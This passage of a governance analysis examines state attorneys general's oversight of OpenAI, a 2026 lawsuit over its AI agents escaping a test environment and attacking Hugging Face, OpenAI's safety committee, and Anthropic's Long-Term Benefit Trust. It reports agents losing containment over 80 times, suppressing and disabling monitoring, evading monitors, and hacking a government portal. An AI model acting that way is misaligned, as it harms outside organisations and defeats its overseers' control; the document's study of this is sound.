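Before the deal, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit only formally in charge. The overlap between the nonprofit's board and the PBC's gives that criticism some force. A nonprofit director who thinks the PBC's board has behaved badly would usually have to vote to remove himself or his colleagues. Hedley, who welcomed the SSC's powers, told Obsolete that the overlap greatly weakens the power to hire and fire directors. The PBC's board also decides which of its members count as independent, and watchdog groups have pointed to potential conflicts involving three of them, including Taylor, because their businesses buy from OpenAI or could profit from its work.

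Defenders point out that the overlap does not remove the directors' legal duties. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He noted that nonprofit directors still owe a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Senator Chris Coons' office, in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit in control while leaving the company free to compete. Jennings told the *Financial Times* that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public". OpenAI's own lawyer, Sarah Eddy, relied on this supervision in Musk's case, reminding the jury that the nonprofit answers to "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general", KTVU reported.

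A court can enforce these terms, so "illusory" is too strong a word, but some are much easier to enforce than others. A missed 21-day notice would be obvious, while a breach of the mission-only rule would be very hard to prove, because directors who approved a risky launch to increase sales could say they had considered only the mission. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require written records of the SSC's reasons, made at the time of each important decision. The California memorandum contains no such requirement, and without those records even the officials who negotiated the rule may struggle to tell whether directors follow it.

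#### Price

The nonprofit's stake grew considerably during the negotiations. The $30 billion reported in January 2025 was roughly 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. The final stake was 26%, worth about $130 billion. The higher percentage explains part of the increase in dollar value, which Obsolete attributes only to OpenAI's rising valuation. At the final valuation of about $500 billion, a 9% to 19% stake would have been worth between $45 billion and $95 billion.

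Jennings also wanted fair financial treatment for the nonprofit, and Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction. She may well have helped to raise the nonprofit's stake. But Musk's offer and the campaigners also created pressure to raise it, and no published document attributes the increase to either attorney general.

Critics object more to what the nonprofit gave up than to the percentage it received. Under the old caps, it would have received nearly all the profit if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the deal to talking a mugger down to half your money, though he thought the earlier plan would have been far worse. OpenAI says the caps suited a world with one dominant AI developer and made less sense with many competitors. The company also needed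 capital, and Altman called a stock-market listing "the most likely path", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely OpenAI was to reach the caps, how high they were and what the warrant is worth. OpenAI has not published enough detail about the caps or the warrant for outsiders to calculate this. Not For Private Gain points out that the warrant pays only if the company grows enormously within a fixed period, which gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed even though its own safety committee may need to order a delay.

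### Structure and conduct

There is good evidence that the attorneys general changed OpenAI's structure, and it is strongest for the October conditions. There is far less evidence that they changed how the company behaves.

The best candidate for a decision changed during the negotiations concerns how ChatGPT talks with vulnerable users. In September 2025 Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI and wrote to its board about reports linking chatbots to suicides. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they reminded the directors that the restructuring was "subject to review" and urged the company to "amplify safety". On 27 October, the date of the California memorandum, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis.

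Obsolete suggests that these changes helped persuade the officials. The order of events is consistent with this, and billions of dollars of investment in OpenAI depended on their decision. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. The press was reporting on the deaths, officials from many states had written to AI companies about children's safety, and California's legislature was considering a bill to restrict companion chatbots. The announcement is only straw-in-the-wind evidence until someone produces a draft, a deadline or an internal message that connects it with the two offices. The memorandum adds little, since it only calls for OpenAI to "continue" its measures to protect teenagers.

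The power to halt releases affects conduct only if the SSC uses it or management anticipates an objection. The attorneys general could act on what they learn from the meetings and notices. But California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relied on general unfair-competition and nuisance law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported.

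## Subpoenas and a lawsuit: the attorneys general after the restructuring

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. California and Delaware had negotiated special powers over OpenAI less than a year earlier, so their response to the attack is a good test of whether they use those powers.

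### From an investigation to a lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation of the attack in September. On 29 or 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry that also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* pointed out that a subpoena does not mean investigators have found a violation.

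Less than seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. It was the first state lawsuit specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint makes two claims. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowing agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and argues that the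 potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to restore money or property gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count many more, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation, but an order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably still affect the company more.

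### More than 80 incidents

The complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had good reason to keep this number low, so the figure is credible as a minimum. It is less clear what OpenAI counted. International Business Times UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. For example, an agent that ignored an instruction to stop but never left the test environment might count as a loss of control without having attacked anyone.

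Bonta's office blurred this distinction in its publicity. It called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint's wording is safer to rely on.

A Vietnamese newspaper report, An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If so, outsiders learned of the other 50 or more because an attorney general asked and then sued, though this does not show that OpenAI tested any model differently.

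### General law instead of the memorandum

Both of California's claims rest on laws that apply to any business in the state. In the complaint's opening summary, California blames an "internal culture" that favours growth over safety and accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. The summary does not mention the board, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or the 2025 memorandum. It also refers to the Foundation and the PBC together as "OpenAI", although the Foundation is supposed to restrain the PBC, and does not say what the Foundation's directors knew about the tests or did about them.

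Bonta sued in the San Francisco Superior Court, the court designated for disputes under the memorandum. But OpenAI has its headquarters in the city, so he would probably have sued there anyway.

A second lawsuit confirms that the legal theory does not depend on OpenAI's charitable structure. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). Of the five companies, only OpenAI has a charity in control of its business.

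Months before Bonta sued, campaigners had asked him to use his charity powers. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that in May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI urged him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras Systems, which the coalition saw as further evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its philanthropic mission. In a coalition letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, campaigners asked him to check whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments under the memorandum. They also called for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Bonta has not announced that he did either.

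He may have had practical reasons to prefer general law. A breach of the mission-only rule on safety would be hard to prove. For the competition claim, he can compare OpenAI's public assurances about its testing with what its agents did, and OpenAI has published much of that evidence. Competition law also provides for penalties.

Bonta may still have used some of the memorandum's weaker powers in private. The memorandum entitles his office to regular meetings with OpenAI, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company says it has briefed the office several times. Some of those briefings could have been the scheduled meetings, but OpenAI might equally have held them because it was under investigation. Either way, they did not give Bonta what he wanted, since he resorted to a subpoena and then complained about the answers.

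The memorandum may have helped him indirectly by keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California. Myrow thinks being OpenAI's home gives the state an advantage, because an order from a judge there could also influence the company's rivals. But California can also sue companies based elsewhere for what they do in the state, so the advantage is probably small.

### Delaware's subpoena

Delaware has also begun to investigate. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the state's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The subpoena lends some credibility to Attorney General Kathy Jennings's earlier remark that her office was not shy about going to court.

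A subpoena requires OpenAI to provide information but does not change its decisions. Delaware could use the information to enforce the conditions of its 2025 clearance or to bring an ordinary consumer case like California's, or it could do nothing. Enforcing the conditions would be much better evidence than California's suit that the restructuring gave the states real control, because Delaware would be using its special authority over OpenAI.

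### How far to trust the complaint

The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge. Nobody has yet sworn to them or been cross-examined about them, as Toner and Sutskever were about Altman's removal. The complaint is therefore weaker evidence than their testimony, even though it comes from a public official.

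The lawsuit's best-supported parts come from OpenAI. Besides the figure of more than 80, Bonta cites a disclosure from early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI can hardly dispute facts it published, but it can dispute Bonta's conclusion that the attack was the predictable result of the company's culture.

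The subpoenas seem to have added little. According to the state, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Those communications may show what OpenAI told the organisations its agents had entered, but probably not whether the SSC discussed the tests beforehand.

OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, Myrow reports. The state disputes the severity claim, citing an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Both sides could be right about cooperation, since a company can give several briefings and still withhold the documents an investigator wants.

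The company's main reply is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found, as its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but so far he has sued only OpenAI.

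If agents also escaped control at companies with different leaders and habits, this reply weakens the state's argument that OpenAI's internal culture explains the attack. It does not weaken the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, because similar accidents at competitors would not excuse that.

No court has ruled on any of this. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentioned no hearing or order since the filing. On 22 November, Bonta's weekly newsletter repeated that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

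### Whether OpenAI changed anything in response

OpenAI has taken many safety measures since July, but the dates rule out crediting the attorneys general with several of them.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Announces the Hugging Face attack | |
| Early August | | Fifteen states demand a halt to the testing that led to it |
| Week of 17 August | Says it will slow model development and overhaul its research and training systems | |
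| 24 August | | Alabama announces an investigation |
| September | Publishes a framework for disclosing incidents (16 September) | California announces its investigation |
| Late September | Pauses training of its latest models | |
| 29 or 30 September | | California serves its subpoena |
| 2 November | | Delaware's subpoena becomes public |
| 16 November | | California sues |

California's investigation cannot have caused the August slowdown, or the safeguards OpenAI described that month, unless Bonta's office put pressure on OpenAI before announcing the investigation. The safeguards included stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). When Pusateri answered the subpoena on 1 October, he listed measures the company had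 already taken and did not promise any new ones (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

The fifteen states' letter is a better candidate for the cause of the slowdown. It told OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the attack until the company could show that it could test safely, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI slowed down soon afterwards. But neither California nor Delaware signed the letter, and the states that signed have no special authority over OpenAI's nonprofit. If the letter caused the slowdown, it did so through outside government pressure, which is a rival explanation to the claim that one of OpenAI's governance bodies changed the decision.

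Even the letter is only straw-in-the-wind evidence. OpenAI had just discovered that it could not contain its own agents, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had brought in outside advisers to review the breach. It would very probably have tightened its testing even if no state had written to it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The September measures are harder to judge. Mint dates California's announcement of its investigation only to September, so its account does not show whether OpenAI's disclosure framework came before or after. Even if California acted first, the fifteen states had been demanding transparency since August. The late-September pause came before the subpoena but may have come after the investigation began. The pause also followed a new incident in which an agent got past several safeguards, which is a more direct explanation.

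Anticipated reaction remains possible, since OpenAI knew that two attorneys general were supervising it and may have acted in August partly to avoid a confrontation with them. An internal message from that month citing California or Delaware as a reason for the slowdown would be strong evidence of this, but none is public. The present evidence gives no good reason to attribute any change in OpenAI's testing or releases to either state.

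A court order could change that, because it would be a public document with a date and specific terms, but it would have to require more than OpenAI was already doing. The state wants better monitoring and more secure test environments, both of which OpenAI promised in August. According to Tom's Hardware, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also asked for a temporary injunction against work on OpenAI's most advanced models without third-party oversight, which is further from the company's plans. If a judge granted the injunction over OpenAI's objection, it would be much easier to show that the order had changed the company's behaviour.

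The lawsuit may also produce evidence about OpenAI's governance bodies. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, could yield a fuller account of what happened. Because the Foundation is a defendant, the state can ask for its records directly, including minutes in which the SSC discussed the tests or the warning signs that OpenAI allegedly missed. Those minutes could show whether the committee objected before July and how management responded. But if the parties settle before trial, the public may never see them.

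## OpenAI's statements that its safety committee reviewed a release

Unless a court case makes the minutes of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) public, outsiders depend on what the company and the committee's members choose to say about it. OpenAI has often described the committee's powers but has said much less about what the committee did with any particular model.

### Who has sat on the committee

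When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on 28 May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Sam Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Six of the nine members, including Altman, therefore worked for OpenAI, which made the committee look more like a management group than a check on management.

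Morris (2024) noted in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team less than ten days earlier and that Altman's role on the new committee could attract scrutiny. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, had just resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran US Cyber Command, joined the safety committee in June 2024, and Zico Kolter joined in August. In September the committee finished a 90-day review and recommended changes in five areas, the first of which was its own independence, and OpenAI adopted them. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. None of them was an OpenAI executive.

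Altman, the chief executive, lost his seat on the committee because of its recommendation, which is some evidence that the committee could act against management's interests. However, he was a member when it made the recommendation, and his membership had looked awkward from the start, so he may have agreed to leave.

The October 2025 restructuring kept the SSC with the nonprofit. Kolter said at the time that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed the authority his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). His account supports the view that the committee could halt a release before the attorneys general set their conditions, although Kolter, as its chair, has an obvious reason to describe it as strong from the start.

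Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that he also attends meetings of the public benefit corporation's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet the states' condition that, within a year, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board.

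Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a committee just for show would be less likely to appoint someone who says this in public. His statement is evidence that he is willing to object, but not that he has objected to anything. He published it six days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, so he probably had no part in the committee's work on that model.

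### How a release reaches the committee

Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which OpenAI was rewriting by August 2026, staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that advises management, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive or a designee then decides and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

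A release does not have to wait for the SSC at any point in this sequence. The framework sets no deadline for the committee to review a model and does not require its consent, so a launch goes ahead unless someone stops it. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that the committee "reviewed" a release even if the review took place a week after the public started using the model. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release, but did not say that the SSC conducts these reviews.

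The review process should leave useful records inside the company. In its framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports that the Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI does not promise the same for the SSC. The advisory group's records could still show what management planned when the SSC became involved. Suppose the advisory group recommended deployment, the chief executive approved it, and the model shipped six weeks later with an extra safeguard. The SSC would then be a plausible cause of the change. If the advisory group had asked for the safeguard, management probably changed the plan itself.

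### What OpenAI has said the committee did

In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that the SSC had examined the criteria the company used to judge whether o1, its first "reasoning" model, was fit for launch, as well as the results of the model's safety evaluations. OpenAI did not say what the committee concluded, whether anyone objected, or whether the model changed.

The dates weaken this claim. OpenAI published it on 16 September, four days after releasing a preview version of o1. The California memorandum traces the SSC's authority to a board resolution dated 15 September. If the committee reviewed the preview before launch, it probably did so while its announced role was still to make recommendations and Altman was still a member. The newly independent committee may also have reviewed the full version of o1, which came out in December.

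The public statements about the SSC use verbs of very different strength.

| Verb | What OpenAI or Kolter has said | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Briefed | Leadership will brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases | A promise about future models |
| Reviewed | The SSC reviewed o1's launch criteria and test results | A named model, with no outcome given |
| Approved | The SSC would approve an integrated safety framework | A company policy |
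| Required a change | The SSC recommended changes in five areas, which OpenAI adopted | Company practice, and a recommendation, not an order |
| Delayed | The SSC can delay a release | A power, with no example of its use |

Only "required a change" and "delayed" would describe an intervention in a release, and none of these statements applies either verb to a model.

Some of OpenAI's most detailed safety statements of 2026 do not mention the committee. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra launched, lists seven points about the model's safety, none of which refers to the SSC. The omission is weak evidence about the committee's role in the launch, because the overview is a short summary and the separate system card gives more detail. In November the company wrote that "we" were holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet safety standards. It could have written "we" whether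 its chief executive or its nonprofit's directors had made the decision.

In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required a change to one, because its proceedings are confidential. "Request" is weaker than the wording in the states' agreements, since management can turn down a request, but he may have been speaking loosely.

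The chair's refusal to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release is almost no evidence either way. Saying yes would raise awkward questions about which model and why, and saying no would make the committee look idle. A chair who keeps proceedings confidential would decline in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. His testimony in Musk's case is also weak evidence, though slightly stronger because OpenAI's lawyers had a reason to ask him for an example.

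The committee has good reasons to keep some details of its reviews confidential. Executives may tell it less if they expect their words to be published, and details of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help attackers. But the committee could still publish how many releases it examined in a year and how many it delayed or allowed only with conditions.

### Five marks of a credible announcement

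Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that people can send without giving anything up or facing a penalty for lying. Five features make a company's announcement more credible than cheap talk: specific content, a sacrifice by the company, publication before the outcome was known, an outsider who can check it, and a penalty for falsehood.

OpenAI's claim about o1 does poorly on most of them. A useful comparison is *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it slowed its research after the Hugging Face attack.

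The August 2026 account contains details that someone could prove wrong. OpenAI wrote that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also said monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, and that it aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The o1 claim names a model and two kinds of material, but someone with the minutes could disprove it only by showing that the committee never looked at that material.

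Saying that directors had reviewed o1 made OpenAI look careful and had no downside for the company. In August it admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research", which investors and customers would not have welcomed. But the admission also helped OpenAI, which needed to look responsible after its agents had attacked another company. A clearer example of a statement against OpenAI's interest, which it had little reason to invent, is its disclosure at the Astra launch that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to.

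A company that announces reviews only after launches never has to report one that ended in a refusal. OpenAI published its claim about o1 when the preview was already out. Most of the August account also describes past events, but in it OpenAI stated that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and employees would have noticed if that was untrue.

Outsiders had no practical way to check the o1 claim. They could check little more of the August account, although OpenAI promised a technical report on the attack and said it intended to involve external organisations. Altman later said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026). Even generous access might not help with claims about the SSC,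 because an evaluator can test whether a model's safeguards work without learning who insisted on them. To check the committee's role, someone would need its minutes or an interview with its members.

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, an unexplained statement that his own committee reviewed a model should carry little weight.

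The August account is much more credible than the o1 claim, but it covers what OpenAI did, not who made the company do it. OpenAI did not mention the SSC in it, so even if every figure is accurate, the account is not evidence that a governance body intervened.

### What the law punishes

The fifth mark, a penalty for falsehood, has become stronger since 2024. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Statements that were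 made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

Under SB 53, a false claim that the SSC had reviewed a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would probably count as a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk. Kolter told O'Brien that the SSC also considers AI's effects on mental health. The act would probably not cover a false claim that the committee had reviewed a chatbot's behaviour towards distressed users, because it concerns single incidents on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

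OpenAI's choice of statutory framework narrows the law's reach further. The company addresses the new laws in its Frontier Governance Framework, while its separate Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond those laws (OpenAI, 2026). The Frontier Governance Framework does not promise that the SSC will look at each model, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. A launch without any involvement by the committee would therefore not clearly break the framework that SB 53 enforces.

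Other laws could apply to the same statement. In its pending suit, California already uses its unfair-competition law against OpenAI's claims about its testing. The EU's AI Act permits fines for developers of general-purpose models that give the European Commission incorrect information when it requests it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, far more than a single SB 53 penalty. But that rule covers answers to a regulator and would not apply to a blog post.

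Securities law may matter most once OpenAI sells shares to the public, because investors who lose money can sue over a material falsehood. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence, a distinction that matters for claims about internal review.

Suppose a company announces that its safety committee reviewed a new model. If the committee never saw the model, the statement is false and several of these laws could apply. If the committee voted against the launch and management overrode it, the statement is literally true but could be an unlawful half-truth, because readers would assume the committee was satisfied. If the members spent ten minutes on a slide presentation and asked no questions, the statement is true and probably lawful. Sceptics worry most about this last case, and the law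 does little about it. A company can also avoid liability for such statements by not mentioning its committee.

SB 53's penalties did not apply when OpenAI made its claim about o1, because the act did not yet exist. General consumer and securities law did apply, but the claim was so limited that a court would have found little in it misleading.

### Taking the statements at face value

There are good reasons to believe OpenAI when it says that the SSC reviewed something. Committee members, executives and the staff who prepared the papers would know if the claim was invented, and former employees have contradicted the company in public and under oath. A fabricated review would also damage the scientific reputations of Kolter and Christiano. Two states are investigating OpenAI, so it would risk a lot and gain little by lying about a meeting.

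The same statement could also be treated as a straw in the wind, because OpenAI could truthfully write "reviewed" whether the committee transformed the release or merely heard about it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, made a similar point about the committee's powers after the 2025 agreements. He told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, or just "words on paper".

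Both positions are right, but about different claims. It is reasonable to accept that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee saw o1's test results, but not to conclude that the committee changed the release.

The wording may even count slightly against an intervention. OpenAI's September 2024 post was meant to present the SSC as a serious check on the company, and an example of a change the committee had demanded would have supported that. Suppose the probability that OpenAI would have written only "reviewed" is 0.9 if the committee had not changed the o1 release, and 0.6 if it had, because OpenAI might have preferred to keep the change private. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.67, and a prior probability of 0.2 that the committee changed the release falls to about 0.14. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks OpenAI would almost always hide such a change should not adjust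 the prior.

OpenAI could make a stronger announcement without revealing much. Before a launch, it could say that the SSC had refused to clear the model until staff completed a named test, and give the date of the refusal and the launch date that management had planned. It could also send the minutes to the attorneys general, who could confirm the account without publishing the minutes.

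## What Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is recorded as having done

Anthropic publicly names the people its Trust appoints, so the Trust's appointments are easier to trace than the decisions of OpenAI's safety committee, whose chair will not discuss them. The Trust's part in decisions about models and safety policy is much harder to document. The hardest case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short.

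### What the Trust may do, and since when

Anthropic gave the Trust power over the board in 2023, when it created the Class T stock at the close of a funding round. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the Trust would begin with one of five board seats and move up to two and then three. Anthropic announced that the Trust's directors became a majority in April 2026, when the Trust elected Vas Narasimhan. In July, Anthropic still wrote on its transparency page that the Trust could appoint a majority "over time".

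The Trust's other rights come from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk from its models. By 2024 the company had to consult the trustees before changing the policy, though the board decided. It also had to send them its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it.

RSP 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, gave the Trust something closer to a veto. Under this version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models and explaining why it is continuing to develop and deploy them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the AI governance organisation GovAI, the board and the Trust must both approve a report if the decision to continue rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what already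 exists. For example, a model that could help someone make a weapon would add little marginal risk if a competitor's public model already gave the same help. An outside check is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument tempting.

However, the Trust's approval right is narrow. Anthropic doesn't need approval if it concludes that the overall risk is acceptable without comparing itself with competitors. The trustees also approve a report rather than the launch itself. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required the board to sign off on any model above a certain capability level, which version 3.0 doesn't do.

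The Trust may also be able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. *The Filing*, an anonymous blog post on thesythesis.ai, lists this among the Trust's powers, but it is much weaker evidence than the policy itself.

### The directors and trustees it has chosen

| Date | Act | Person chosen |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Elects a director | Jay Kreps, head of the data-software company Confluent |
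| May 2025 | Elects a director | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| June 2025 | Chooses a trustee | Richard Fontaine, a national-security expert |
| January 2026 | Chooses a trustee | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court |
| February 2026 | Elects a director | Chris Liddell, a former White House official |
| April 2026 | Elects a director | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis |
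| Later in 2026 | Chooses a trustee | Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve |

The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", the company said when Fontaine joined. Fontaine said he talked with the Trust and with Dario and Daniela Amodei before his appointment. Management can therefore influence the choice of people who are supposed to restrain it. A candidate whom the Amodeis distrusted might never reach the final stage, and outsiders would not hear about it.

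The Trust has also lost most of its expertise in AI safety. Its five founding members included Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Both had left by mid-2024. Two more founders, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, finished their terms in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Cuéllar left later that year. The three remaining members were Fontaine, Bernanke and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic intends the Trust to have five members.

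Mowshowitz describes the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The distinction matters most for the Risk Reports, because a former central banker can tell whether a company followed its own procedures but would struggle to dispute a claim that a model adds little to the danger a competitor's model already poses. The trustees can ask experts for help, and a right to request outside review would be particularly useful to them.

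### Whether an election changed a later decision

To show that one of these elections changed a decision as well as the board's membership, a researcher would need evidence that a director the Trust chose led the board to depart from management's plan.

It is unclear whether management would have chosen different people. All four directors are senior executives whom a company preparing for a stock-market listing might recruit anyway, and there is no public sign that the Amodeis wanted somebody else. Without the Trust, stockholders would have filled the seats, and some would probably have gone to investors. Yasmin Razavi, who joined the board after her firm led a funding round, holds such a seat. The Trust has probably made the board less dependent on investors, but this effect comes from the company's structure and does not prove that the trustees overruled management.

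Narasimhan and Liddell are the only members of the board's safety and risk committee, so that committee is the best place to look for a changed decision. Reuters reports that Hastings, another of the Trust's choices, is the lead independent director. These posts give the three men opportunities to object. But Anthropic hasn't disclosed what the committee has refused or changed, and nobody has connected an objection by any of the three to the company's release and training decisions in 2026.

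Because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating committee, according to Reuters. The Trust still chooses the directors for its own seats, but its power has given management more say over the others.

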